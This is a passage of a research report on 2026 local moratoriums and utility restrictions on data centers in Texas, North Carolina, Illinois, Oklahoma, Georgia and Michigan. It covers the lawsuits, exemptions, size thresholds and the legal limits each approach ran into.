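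Many moratoriums are poorly drafted. Of the 348 that Bommarito analyzed, about 59 percent don't define the use they regulate, 77 percent contain no exemptions, and only about one in five has the detailed findings that courts expect. These figures are approximate and include moratoriums on solar farms and batteries. Leaving out a definition or exemptions doesn't necessarily void a moratorium. But a missing definition makes it unclear whether the pause covers a hospital's server room, and a developer with a permit has a reason to sue if there are no exemptions.

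### Hill County, Texas

On May 12, 2026, the commissioners of Hill County, a rural county south of Dallas, voted 3–2 to pause new data centers and energy storage for up to one year. Several developers had approached the county in the weeks before the vote. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said they were "coming faster than we can keep up with", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). The pause appears to have been the first data center moratorium by a Texas county.

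The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court on May 27 for $100 million in damages. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company said it held contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million to build a 1,235 MW data center. Texas cities can zone land, but Texas counties generally can't, so RCM Hill's main argument was that the county had no power to stop construction. A state senator had made the same objection in Hood County, where the commissioners voted down a moratorium.

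On June 4, eight days after RCM Hill sued, the Hill County commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium they had adopted 23 days earlier. They replaced it with a checklist for data center developers. Shane Brassell, the county judge, who presides over the commissioners, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the moratorium had still been a success and that the checklist had a firmer legal basis. RCM Hill, which had asked for $100 million, then dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, WilmerHale reports. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether a Texas county can adopt a moratorium. But the prospect of defending a claim that large may be enough to deter a small county from adopting or keeping one.

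A judge ruled against developers in another Texas case, KTTZ (2026) reported in July. The companies behind two campuses called Project Red and Project Yellow had argued that they were entitled to automatic approval because county officials had missed a 30-day deadline. The defendants argued that the deadline didn't apply to this kind of project. The companies indicated that they would appeal.

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it held, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again.

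### Chatham County, North Carolina

Chatham County, next to Orange County, adopted a 12-month moratorium on February 11, 2026. It covers data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines in the county's unincorporated areas (Chatham County, 2026). The ordinance cites water and electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions, pollution, electronic waste and noise, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*, a page of Bommarito's online inventory. The commissioners acted after interest arose in a large data center at an industrial park in Moncure.

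The park's owner, ECO TIP West, sued the county in state court on April 23. In its *Complaint* (2026), the company says it has spent more than $11 million since 2022 on a data center of about 750 MW, which would include cryptocurrency mining. The site is zoned for heavy industry, and the county's code allows data processing there by right if it has public water and sewer.

The case depends largely on what happened over two days in October 2025. Duke Energy, the electric utility, wanted proof that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29, the company's lawyer emailed the county attorney that the project would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. The county issued a zoning interpretation the same day, under which the project would need a special use permit unless the site was connected to public water and sewer. The next day, after the water utility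 confirmed that it could serve the site, the county's planning director wrote that the use was allowed by right.

ECO TIP West argues that this document was a development permit under state law and that, because nobody appealed it within 30 days, it gave the company vested rights. The company also asked the court to declare the whole moratorium invalid and to award damages and legal fees. It also accused county officials of planning the pause in private with opponents of data centers. The weak point in its case is that a court could read the document as describing the zoning rather than approving a project.

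The company also says there was nothing to study, because Duke and the water utility had confirmed that they could serve the site. That answers the county's concerns about supply, but not those about noise and pollution. The moratorium ends in February 2027 at the latest, and Duke expects to have power for the project between 2028 and 2030, so the pause may not delay the opening much. The greater danger for the company is that the county will use the time to write permanent rules that restrict or prohibit the project. A vested right would protect the project from those rules as well.

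By mid-September 2026, a state judge had ruled for the company. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* describes the decision as an exemption for one developer in its headline, but as a rejection of the moratorium in its summary. The difference matters to every other developer in the county, and later events fit an exemption better. WFAE (2026) still listed Chatham's moratorium as running to February 2027. That list probably dates from October or later, because it also includes a six-month pause in Raleigh ending on April 6, 2027. *Chatham County Roundup* (Stuckey, 2026) reported that the commissioners also held a public hearing on data center rules shortly before December 1, leaving them about ten weeks to adopt rules before the moratorium ends.

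In Forsyth County, also in North Carolina, a proposed moratorium failed at the end of September after the county attorney warned of possible lawsuits (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

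## What did the North Carolina pauses cover and leave out?

Under North Carolina law, moratoriums do not apply to projects that are far enough along, so most of the state's pauses affect only later proposals. Rowan County's pause did not cover the project that residents had come to protest.

### Rowan County

Rowan County lies northeast of Charlotte. Around 2021, Red Rock Developments began planning an industrial park on farmland along Long Ferry Road, near Interstate 85. It expected to spend $198 million on six buildings, and the county commissioners agreed to reimburse it for $4.2 million of infrastructure, according to the Salisbury Post's *Commissioners approve $4.2 million infrastructure reimbursement for Long Ferry Road industrial park*.

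In 2024 Red Rock asked the county to add data centers to the uses allowed on the site. Todd Ward, a company vice president, told the planning board that a data center might bring fewer jobs but would pay much more property tax. A neighbor and a board member raised concerns about noise. Ward replied that the county's existing limits of 65 decibels at night and 70 by day would apply, and the board unanimously recommended the change, according to the Salisbury Post's *Planning board recommends change to potential usages in Red Rock development* (2024).

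EDC Charlotte LLC bought the land in November 2025 for about $174 million, or roughly $435,000 an acre, according to Salisbury Post excerpts republished by the Rowan County Democrats (2026). *Data center moratorium fever grows across North Carolina* (Thomae, 2026) reports that the data center company Edged Energy is behind the 400-acre project and has begun work there. Rowan County (2026) said in a March 26 press release that the buyer had named no end user, that the county had paid no incentives to any data center company, and that the project needed no further approval from the commissioners.

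Many neighbors said they first heard of a data center when construction started. Alfini (2026) reports in *Neighbors protest a potential data center development in Rowan County* that one of them, Sal Cerbone, went door to door and found that most people on the road hadn't heard of a rezoning either. The county replied that it had held six public hearings since 2021, put up signs, and sent mailers in June and August 2024 that mentioned data centers. Its release describes mailing notices only to the adjoining landowners it was required to notify, which may explain why people farther along the road got none. But a man who lives directly across from the site said he hadn't received one either.

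More than 100 people came to the Rowan County commissioners' meeting on April 20, and nearly 30 spoke against the Long Ferry Road project. They wanted the proposed one-year moratorium to cover it. The county had ruled that out two weeks earlier, when its *Legislative Hearing Notice* (2026) exempted seven parcels owned by EDC Charlotte. The notice cites the state's moratorium statute and common law, the source of some vested rights, but doesn't specify which approvals protect the project. The board's chairman, Greg Edds, told residents that state law left the county no choice, and that the work under way was for a power substation that could serve any kind of development.

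WFAE's *Rowan County approves one-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reported a unanimous vote. The Salisbury Post reported that the moratorium had passed but needed a second vote because one commissioner had left early, according to the summary in Ground News' *RoCo passes data center moratorium, over 100 residents express data center opposition* (2026). Both reports can be right, because the vote was probably 4–0. The board has five members, and the Rowan County Democrats identify Craig Pierce as the one who walked out. The second vote must have followed two weeks later, because Rowan County's *Notice of Expert Presentation* (2026) gives the ordinance's adoption date as May 4. Rowan's moratorium therefore dates from May, although Bommarito's inventory lists it under April.

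The ordinance directs the commissioners to study both the benefits and the effects of data centers. Rowan County's *Data Center Moratorium Legislative Hearing Notice* (2026) set a July 20 hearing where residents could describe their concerns and the standards they wanted, with three minutes per speaker and one hour in total. On August 17 the commissioners heard from industry experts and took no public comment during or after the presentation. The county's list of topics for that session began with economic benefits and covered noise and environmental effects only by listing measures to reduce them.

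The board also discussed possible standards and incentives that evening, according to Govly's short summary, *Board of Commissioners Meeting* (2026). The county doesn't appear to have published draft rules since then. Its notice for the August session left open whether the zoning ordinance needed any changes.

### The city of Salisbury

Salisbury, the county seat, controls its own zoning, so the county's pause doesn't apply there. On June 2, a month after the county adopted its moratorium, the city council changed its development ordinance to let companies apply to build data centers, with limits on size, noise and water use. The developer Trammell Crow had requested the change in October 2025 on behalf of Flexential, which rents data center space to businesses and public agencies.

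The vote created a way to apply but didn't approve Flexential's building. In the City of Salisbury's *Responses to Questions from Community Meeting* (2026), staff recommended that each data center go through a conditional rezoning, in which the council holds a hearing on the specific project and can attach binding conditions. They expected this to take three to four months. They were also considering limiting noise at the boundary with any home to the level of normal conversation, usually put at about 60 decibels, which is a little below the county's night limit. The draft required closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water.

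Flexential plans a building of about 400,000 square feet that would draw 55 MW, enough for roughly 45,000 homes based on average use over a year. The company told residents that it would cool the building with air and use less than 1,000 gallons of water a day, for bathrooms and landscaping. The city expects about 40 permanent jobs and has offered no tax incentives. Flexential also told residents that the projects in the national news ask for 300 MW to over a gigawatt, and that its own request was less than 5 percent of that. But 55 MW is 18 percent of 300 MW and 5.5 percent of a gigawatt. The project would still draw less power than the average data center that opened in 2025.

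The two approaches give residents different kinds of influence. The county makes future developers wait, but its commissioners have no vote left on the Edged campus. The city has put nothing on hold, but if the council follows its staff's advice, it can still refuse Flexential or set conditions.

### Orange County and Apex

Orange County had no large data centers and few places to put one when its commissioners voted 6–0 for a moratorium on April 21. The county attorney, John Roberts, said that a lack of water limited the possible sites, according to WFAE's *Orange County passes one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). Roberts also said that the county's development ordinance didn't mention data centers, so staff wouldn't know which standards to apply to an application.

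Everyone who spoke at the hearing supported the pause. Ashley Parker, who farms north of Hillsborough, said the state had just had its third-driest first quarter since 1895 and that drought was ruining crops. The commissioners had asked for a study on March 5, and staff presented it on March 17.

In Apex, a town near Raleigh, a developer proposed a data center near Old U.S. 1 but withdrew in March after months of opposition. The town council voted unanimously on April 14 for a moratorium that runs from April 28, 2026 to April 27, 2027, or until the town adopts new rules.

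The Town of Apex (2026) set no minimum size in its definition of a data center and included dedicated space within a building, so the definition covers far more than AI campuses. But the ordinance exempts server rooms that support a hospital, bank, school or office on the same site, as long as they don't mainly serve outside customers. This avoids the uncertainty about hospitals that arises when a moratorium doesn't define data centers.

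The ordinance is weaker in its account of alternatives, which state law requires. It states that the town looked for alternatives to a moratorium and found none, but it doesn't name any that the town considered. After the vote, Mayor Jacques Gilbert said, "I'm not interested in a data center in Apex," according to Price (2026) in *Apex approves yearlong pause on data-center projects*. A developer could quote him to argue that the town had made up its mind before the study began.

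### Charlotte, Hillsborough and the Triangle

Reports give different lengths for the pauses in Charlotte and Hillsborough because both places voted more than once. Charlotte's council voted on June 8 to impose a 150-day pause, through November 5. In October, it extended the pause to as late as October 2027.

Hillsborough, the seat of Orange County, first adopted a 60-day pause, from May 28 to July 27. The mayor, Mark Bell, told Thomae that no developer had approached the town and that nobody spoke at the first hearing. The board planned to study data centers for 30 days and write rules in the next 30, according to the town's *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratoria on Development Approvals for Data Centers* (2026). On June 22, the board decided that staff needed more time and extended the pause to May 27, 2027. Eight residents spoke at the June 22 hearing, all in favor, according to the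 town's *Town Board Meeting Summary* (2026).

Most of the larger governments in the Triangle, the region around Raleigh, Durham and Chapel Hill, adopted pauses over the following months. The table combines the local ordinances and notices with the list in WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026). Several of these pauses can end early if the government adopts new rules.

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Latest end date |
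|---|---|---|
| Chatham County | February 11 | February 2027 |
| Wendell | April 13 | End of December 2026 |
| Apex | April 14 | April 27, 2027 |
| Orange County | April 21 | April 2027 |
| Rowan County | May 4, after a first vote on April 20 | One year |
| Harnett County | May | One year |
| Hillsborough | May 27, extended June 22 | May 27, 2027 |
| City of Durham | By mid-June | May 2027 |
| Charlotte | June 8, extended in October | October 2027 |
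| Durham County | August 24 | May 2027 |
| Cary | Late August | About February 2028 (18 months) |
| Raleigh | About October | April 6, 2027 |

Other counties adopted longer pauses. Northampton County, in the rural northeast, chose 32 months, Atwater (2026) reports. That is as long as the Lake Tahoe moratorium that the Supreme Court considered in 2002. Northampton residents said that nondisclosure agreements had shut them out of earlier negotiations between industry and the county. Counties were still adopting pauses in late November, when Chowan County's commissioners voted 3–2 for one that lasts until November 2027, according to Layton (2026), in *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*.

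According to WFAE, Durham County's pause exempts data centers that are under 100,000 square feet, use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators. *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*, by the deputy county manager (Jones, 2026), mentions only the size limit. The exemption was the main dispute at the August 24 meeting. The Research Triangle Foundation, which spoke for the 400 companies in the region's research park, asked the board to keep it, and residents asked the board to remove it. The board kept it and passed the moratorium 4–1, with Nida Allam voting against because of the exemption.

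Critics of the exemption argue that floor space is a poor guide to how much water a data center needs, and that power demand is a better one. *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* (2026), published on a website about the Haw River, makes this case. If a 100,000-square-foot building used as much power per square foot as Flexential plans to use in Salisbury, it would draw about 14 MW, as much as 11,000 homes. A building full of AI processors could draw several times more. Floor space, however, is easy to check on a building plan. Commissioner Larissa Williamson said the county had no power to enforce limits on electricity use and might not be able to tell whether an operator was using more than it had certified.

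### Pausing before and after a proposal

Most of North Carolina's early pauses weren't responses to a specific project. *North Carolina Moratoria* lists 12 data center pauses that passed at least a first vote between December 2025 and April 2026. Only two of the places, Chatham and Rowan, had a live project. The developer in Apex had already withdrawn. Brevard, Canton and Kings Mountain had received inquiries, and Gates County had heard that developers were looking in the area. The inventory names no project or inquiry in the other five: Orange and Swain counties, Boone, Clyde and Wendell.

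The pauses did little to stop the projects that had prompted them. Rowan exempted the Edged campus from the start, and in Chatham a judge ruled for the developer. Charlotte's pause followed a campaign against two data centers in the east of the city. The local branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation went door to door near one of them, owned by American Tower Corporation, and found that many residents didn't know about it. Both projects can continue because the city exempts projects approved or with complete applications before June 8. In Apex, opponents succeeded before there was a moratorium.

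A government that acts before anyone applies faces no such exemptions and can have its rules ready for the first application, but it may have more trouble showing that a pause is necessary. Hillsborough's definition of a data center and several of its reasons for the pause match Apex's nearly word for word. Hillsborough adds its own concerns about extending utilities, and Bell told Thomae that the town's water and sewer systems couldn't support a hyperscale data center. A weak ordinance may never reach a court if no developer wants to build there.

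A county that acts early may still be unable to write strict rules, because a pause doesn't remove the limits set by North Carolina's down-zoning law. Forsyth County has rejected one data center, but its code already allows data centers by right in many nonresidential districts. The down-zoning law protects landowners against losing uses their zoning already allows, which limits some of the restrictions the county could add, Montgomery (2026) writes in *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*.

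A county pause can also leave out land inside towns, as Rowan's does. In August, Yadkin County paused data centers for two years, but two projects in the town of Yadkinville kept moving forward, according to Laissle (2026) in *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium*. Sanford and Lee County decided against a moratorium, which local officials said would create a "legal quagmire", and updated their rules for data centers instead.

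### The industry's objection

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, argues that moratoriums discourage other employers as well as data centers. Dan Diorio, its head of state policy, told Thomae that a moratorium signals that an area is "closed for business". He also said that data centers generated more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes in North Carolina in 2024.

That figure doesn't show how much a particular county would lose by waiting. It combines state and local taxes from an industry with at least 93 data centers in the state, or about $14 million per data center on average. The largest sites presumably account for much more. A one-year pause would also delay a new project's revenue rather than eliminate it, unless the developer went elsewhere.

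Local officials mostly answered that they needed time to write rules. Dimple Ajmera, a Charlotte council member, said the question was whether the city had the right policies to manage data centers, not whether data centers were good or bad. In August, City of Charlotte (2026) slides for a council committee listed needs that included new zoning categories for hyperscale facilities and clearer performance standards. Gilbert said Apex could make up the lost revenue in other ways. Allam, who wanted a stricter pause in Durham County, argued that a nine-month delay costs a company only money, while the effects on residents' health and finances could last a lifetime.

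Some local officials want the tax revenue. Spencer and East Spencer, the two towns on either side of Long Ferry Road, may eventually grow to include the Edged site. Their officials told the Salisbury Post that the campus could pay for better roads and public facilities, according to excerpts published by the Rowan County Democrats.

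## What did the Midwest, Oklahoma City and Atlanta decide?

Outside North Carolina, the pauses varied more in which data centers they stopped. Champaign County, Illinois, halted any new data center with at least 10,000 square feet of computing space. Oklahoma City halted all new data centers, then allowed those drawing less than 75 MW. Atlanta restricted where data centers can be built, while several surrounding counties adopted pauses.

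### Champaign County, Illinois

When Champaign County voted, residents still didn't know who wanted to build there. John Hall, the county's planning and zoning director, said one company had made a serious proposal for land west of the city of Champaign. He said he hadn't signed a nondisclosure agreement, but he wouldn't name the company unless it applied. A speaker at the April meeting said her husband, a farmer, had received notice of a 313-acre data center in the village of Mahomet, according to CU-CitizenAccess' *Champaign County put brakes on "mystery" data centers* (2026). The three data centers that Colocation Plus runs in the county are each no bigger than 2,000 square feet.

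Champaign County wrote its pause as a zoning amendment, which is slow to adopt. *Case 196-AT-26 Preliminary Memorandum* (Campo and Hall, 2026) sets out a schedule that began with a committee vote on February 5 and could not reach a final vote before April 23. County minutes show that committee members worried a developer might apply in the meantime.

The main dispute was over how long the pause should last. On April 9 the committee cut the proposed term from twelve months to nine, as a compromise with those who wanted six. Construction unions supported nine months. Krissy Webber of Roofers Local 97 told the county board that "at some point, more time doesn't mean better policy", as quoted in IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). Emily Rodriguez, a board member, proposed going back to twelve months because staff had said they couldn't write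 the rules in nine. Andrew Rehn of the Prairie Rivers Network, an environmental group, argued that the longer term would make little difference if staff finished early, since the pause would end once the county adopted its rules.

More than 100 people attended the Champaign County Board's meeting on April 23. The board restored the pause's twelve-month length over some members' objections, then approved the pause unanimously. Mahomet Daily's *Champaign County Board Places Yearlong Halt on Large Data Centers* reports that the pause applies only to unincorporated land and that smaller or existing data centers can keep operating. Staff's January proposal would have held pending projects until the pause ended. It also committed the county to research how large data centers affect groundwater.

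By August, a Champaign County task force had drafted replacement rules. They would require a special use permit from the county board for any data center with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area or a power rating of 24 MW. Buildings would have to be 1,000 feet from neighbors' buildings, and cooling would have to be closed-loop. The task force hadn't settled on a noise limit, according to the papers for the county's *Data Center Activities Task Force* (2026).

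Dozens of residents attended an August 31 meeting on the draft, and many said it was too weak. Rodriguez, who chairs the task force, told them the county had no legal authority to ban data centers, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County officials say they can’t ban data centers* (2026).

On October 13 the board unanimously adopted a policy of offering no property tax breaks to hyperscale data centers. According to the resolution, no company had approached the board about building one (IPM Newsroom (2026), in *Champaign County Board passes resolution prohibiting tax breaks for data centers*). The company that Hall wouldn't name may therefore have talked only to county staff. Mahomet ended its own talks with a developer, Clean Cloud Energy, that month after residents objected (Bottar (2026), in *Mahomet ends talks with data center developer after community backlash*).

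The pause expires in mid-April 2027. Before then, the rules must go through the land use committee, the zoning board of appeals and the county board. The pause took eleven weeks to go from the committee to the final vote. At that pace, the task force would have to finish its draft by late January, which is about when a nine-month pause would have expired.

### Carver and other Midwestern places

The city council of Carver, a small city in Carver County, Minnesota, voted unanimously on April 6 to pause data centers for up to one year. No developer had proposed one, and no site within the city limits was large enough, but community development director Erin Smith said the city might later annex a site that size. The zoning code didn't mention data centers, and Smith wanted rules in place before anyone applied.

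Carver staff plan to spend the year watching other cities. According to *Minnesota Moratoria*, a page of Bommarito's online inventory, consultants and the planning commission will also contribute to the study. The city attorney, Dave Anderson, said Carver might be able to ban data centers outright, but not while allowing very similar industrial uses. He also warned that large companies "might not blink if it means making an example out of a city" (CC Local News, *Carver Adopts Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Bommarito's April table lists Carver and Champaign County as pending, but both had voted by the end of that month.

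The six-month pause in Morgan County, Illinois, ran out in October unless the county board extended it.

Lansing, Michigan, took longer. The AI company Deep Green withdrew its proposal for a downtown data center in April, which left the city council under less pressure to act quickly. The council received a draft moratorium later that month but didn't pass one until July, when it voted 7–1 for a 182-day pause, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). The pause ends around mid-January 2027.

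Some Illinois counties decided against a pause. Sangamon County, about an hour from Champaign, approved a $500 million data center in April after several contentious meetings (MPR News, *As people protest data centers across the Heartland*, 2026). A county committee also approved new data center rules that spring. On November 19, residents were still asking for a moratorium and told the committee that those rules protected them too little (Raju, *Residents ask for data center moratorium, more representation*, 2026).

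McLean County adopted restrictive zoning in June without pausing first, while its two main cities, Bloomington and Normal, chose six-month pauses (Stahly (2026), in *McLean County Board approves restrictive data center zoning requirements*). McLean's approach put rules in place sooner, but it also let developers apply while the county was writing them.

### Oklahoma City and Tulsa

On April 21, Oklahoma City's council voted unanimously to stop accepting or processing rezoning requests and permits for new or expanded data centers. The pause took effect immediately and was to last until December 31, 2026, or until the council adopted new zoning rules. It applied to data centers of any size. Two pending rezoning requests were exempt, according to the City of Oklahoma City's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Other developers could appeal for an exemption.

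Oklahoma City's manager, Craig Freeman (2026), told the council in a memo that the zoning code had no category for data centers and that the city was already rewriting it. Several companies had been talking to city staff, and Freeman said some of their projects were "getting to the hyperscale size" (quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center moratorium in OKC*, 2026).

The council narrowed the pause four weeks later. On May 19, employees of local data center companies crowded the council chambers. Trevor Francis, who runs Scale Datacenters, told the council that his companies had invested $250 million in the city. The council voted 7–2 to exempt data centers that use less than 75 MW, enough power for roughly 60,000 homes. These data centers still need zoning approval and permits, a process that includes public comment.

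The amendment also exempted by name a Scale facility that serves Cerebras, an AI computing company, and the site that houses the Rack59 data center. City officials suggested that the expansions at both sites would fall below 75 MW anyway, so it wasn't clear why the council named them. Scale's facility runs at 10 MW, but Rack59's website advertises up to 175 MW, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council’s data center exemptions raise questions of favoritism* (2026). The named exemption could therefore matter for Rack59 if the site grows.

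JoBeth Hamon, one of the two members who voted no, said the companies should have used the existing appeal process. "I just have deep discomfort with including specific properties in our policy," she said, as quoted in KGOU's *After pausing data center development, OKC city council adds exemptions* (2026).

On October 27, six months into the pause, the council approved zoning for the city's first hyperscale data center. The developer, Beltline Energy of Atlanta, plans to build on nearly 300 acres at the city's western edge. Its request was one of those exempted in April. The council had postponed the decision twelve times since March while staff negotiated over noise and utility use. Beltline's lawyer, David Box, called the plan the "most restrictive and most regulated" of its kind that he had worked on in the city (Fieldcamp, 2026, *City Council approves zoning for massive data center in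 west OKC*).

Two weeks later, the council voted unanimously to extend the pause through the end of 2027 for data centers above 75 MW. Staff are working with a consultant on a separate zoning category for data centers, according to *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027* (Fieldcamp, 2026).

Tulsa's council unanimously adopted a pause of about nine months on March 25, a month before Oklahoma City acted. Laura Bellis, the councilor who led the effort, called that length "a reasonable compromise" that gave planners enough time to make recommendations. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that the pause exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem, a data center campus in east Tulsa, and didn't affect Project Clydesdale, which was already under construction in the north.

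In August the planning office was proposing to increase the minimum distance between data centers and homes from 250 feet to 1,500 feet, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). Bellis wanted the rules to consider water and electricity use as well as floor space. By early December the council was likely to extend the pause through 2027, although members expected to finish the rules by March 31 (Tomlinson, 2026, *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027*).

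### Atlanta and its neighbors

In September 2024, Atlanta's council adopted a permanent rule barring new data centers near the Beltline, a loop of trails and planned transit around the center of the city, and near the stations of MARTA, the regional rail system.

Land within walking distance of a station is scarce, and a transit system needs people to live and work there. Flexential's 400,000-square-foot building in Salisbury, for example, would have only 40 permanent jobs. An apartment building of that size could hold several hundred homes. A city also has to consider that data centers near housing run cooling equipment all night and have long blank walls that offer little to people on the street.

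A location rule doesn't expire, and a city can adopt it under its ordinary zoning power. But it probably has little effect on the largest projects, because the campuses proposed in DeKalb and Coweta counties need 95 acres or more, and sites that big are hard to find beside a train station. The suburban counties have had to deal with those projects themselves.

Several of these counties have extended their pauses. Cobb County added 180 days in August 2026, extending its pause into 2027 (WSB-TV, *Cobb County commission extends data center moratorium 180 days*, 2026). Cherokee County, which had no ordinance specifically for data centers, more than doubled its pause the same month (WSB-TV, *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote*, 2026). Each county also has a reason to wait for the others, because the first to reopen may receive the applications its neighbors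 are turning away.

DeKalb County, which first paused data centers in July 2025, has gone longest without agreeing on rules. 95.5 WSB's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium through September* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the commissioners extended the pause through September 30. They already had a draft ordinance that would allow data centers in industrial areas and set standards by size and energy needs, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment*. The latest version had increased the minimum distance between data centers and homes from 500 to 750 feet.

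On June 23 the DeKalb County commissioners postponed a decision on the draft to August, then voted it down unanimously later the same day, according to Williams (2026), in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers*. Developers had proposed several data centers in the southwest of the county (Dukes (2026), in *DeKalb County data center freeze extended*). The commissioners have since extended the pause to March 2027. Residents who want no data centers may prefer the pause to strict rules, which would still let some projects in.

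### Which design choices mattered

| Place | What the measure stops | What it leaves out | Length and status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champaign County, Illinois | New data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of processing area | Smaller and existing data centers; land inside cities and villages | 12 months, to April 2027; rules still in draft in October |
| Carver, Minnesota | New data centers | No exemptions reported | Up to 1 year, to April 2027 |
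| Morgan County, Illinois | New data centers | Not recorded | 6 months; due to expire in October 2026 |
| Lansing, Michigan | New data centers | Not recorded | 182 days, to about mid-January 2027 |
| Oklahoma City, Oklahoma | At first all new or expanded data centers; since May, those above 75 MW | Two pending rezonings and two named sites | First to the end of 2026; extended to the end of 2027 |
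| Tulsa, Oklahoma | New data centers | Two phases of Project Anthem; Project Clydesdale | First to the end of 2026; extension through 2027 likely |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | New data center applications | Not recorded | First 100 days; extended to March 2027 after commissioners rejected draft rules |
| Atlanta, Georgia | New data centers near the Beltline and rail stations | The rest of the city | Permanent |

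The exemptions for pending projects mattered most. In both Oklahoma cities, the big projects that were furthest along could continue. Oklahoma City got concessions from Beltline, but through the rezoning, which the council could have refused even without a moratorium. Champaign County's proposed text was stricter on pending projects, but this made little difference because apparently nobody had applied.

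The size thresholds also differ widely. At the power density of Flexential's building, 10,000 square feet would draw about 1.4 MW, and even filled with AI servers, that space would draw well below Oklahoma City's 75 MW. A developer could therefore apply to build a 70 MW data center in Oklahoma City during the pause, but not in rural Champaign County. Oklahoma City's limit exempts ordinary businesses that run their own servers, as the city's lawyers intended, but it also exempts commercial data centers nearly as large as the average one that opened in 2025.

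As in North Carolina, each pause applied only within the boundaries of the government that imposed it. Mahomet could negotiate with a developer while the surrounding county had a moratorium. Piedmont, a suburb of Oklahoma City, approved rezonings for two data center projects, one of them Beltline's, despite months of residents' objections, as Focal News' *Piedmont Council Approves Data Center Rezonings Over Residents' Objections* (2026) reported on December 4.

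The larger governments' first deadlines were too short. Oklahoma City extended its moratorium from eight months to 20, and DeKalb extended its own from 100 days to about 20 months. Tulsa's would go from nine months to 21 if the council approves the extension. All three would then last well over a year, after which judges may be more skeptical of a pause. Oklahoma City and Tulsa can point to zoning work under way, but DeKalb would have to explain why it rejected the rules it had drafted.

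## Can a public utility keep data centers out?

A county or city that pauses data centers uses its control over land use. Utilities have a different kind of control, because a data center needs electricity and usually a water and sewer connection. In April 2026, a water authority in Michigan stopped promising data centers new connections. That same month, Seattle residents began pressing their city, which owns its electric utility, to keep out five large data centers.

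### The duty to serve

Utilities can't choose their customers as freely as other businesses can. A water or electric utility is usually the only one in its area, so a customer it turns away has nowhere else to go. In return for this monopoly, the law generally requires the utility to serve everyone in its territory who asks and is willing to pay, and to treat similar customers alike. In a statement to WXYZ, DTE Energy, a private electric company in Michigan, described this duty to serve as "an obligation to provide safe and reliable service to all residents and businesses". Publicly owned utilities generally have a similar duty, but its details depend on state law.

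The duty has limits. A utility can't supply water or power it doesn't have, and it can make a new customer wait while it builds pipes, lines or treatment capacity. It can also charge the customer for the connection. 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'* quotes a University of Michigan letter opposing a water moratorium. In it, the university accepted three grounds for suspending service: "documented capacity constraints, public health issues, or genuine financing challenges". The university wanted service, so it had a reason to keep the list short, but all three grounds concern the utility's own operations.

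Noise, lost farmland and dislike of AI are not on that list. A council can cite them in a zoning decision, but a utility that cited them to refuse water would be easier to challenge. A utility has more freedom over prices. It can charge a large customer more than a household if the large customer costs more to serve.

### Ypsilanti Township and the water authority

In December 2024 the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced plans for a computing center costing about $1.25 billion. They later chose a site in Ypsilanti Township, west of Detroit. The university expects researchers to use the center for medicine, energy and climate science as well as national security. Los Alamos has confirmed that its work there would include nuclear weapons research.

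The university says the project is not a commercial data center and would use less than a tenth as much energy as one. It expects the center to draw 50 MW at first and up to 100 MW later. The one-tenth comparison is accurate only against campuses of about a gigawatt. At full size, the center would draw more power than the average data center that opened in 2025.

Townships normally respond to such projects through zoning, but the university is exempt from local zoning and building permits, and it pays no property tax. Officials are nevertheless "using every available tool to push back", according to Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information* page. On March 31, 2026, the township board formally opposed the project anywhere in the township. On April 15, it asked the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority to withhold water and sewer service from data centers for at least a year, according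 to WEMU's *Ypsilanti Township asks for YCUA's help to slow down U-M/Los Alamos project* (2026).

The authority serves about 330,000 people in 12 municipalities. Two township officials, Supervisor Brenda Stumbo and Trustee Gloria Peterson, sit on its board. The board voted unanimously on April 22 for a 12-month moratorium.

During the moratorium, the authority won't issue "will-serve" letters (a utility's written promises to supply a project), reserve capacity or commit to building infrastructure for data centers. The Sun Times News' *Ypsilanti Utility Approves Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that the planned studies cover water supply, wastewater capacity, customer rates, infrastructure costs, the environment and emergency planning. The moratorium applies to hyperscale and mid-sized data centers, AI computing facilities and high-performance computing centers. The last category covers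 the university's project even if it isn't a data center.

Jon Ichesco, one of the authority's commissioners, voted yes with some hesitation. He said there was no guarantee the studies would be finished in 12 months, and he wanted to limit the cost of litigation because the authority also represents other communities (Meerschaert (2026), in *YCUA Board of Commissioners approves data center moratorium*). The city of Ypsilanti, which is separate from the township, backed the moratorium on May 19, according to The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti City Council votes in support of YCUA data center moratorium* (2026).

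### How much sewage would two data centers produce?

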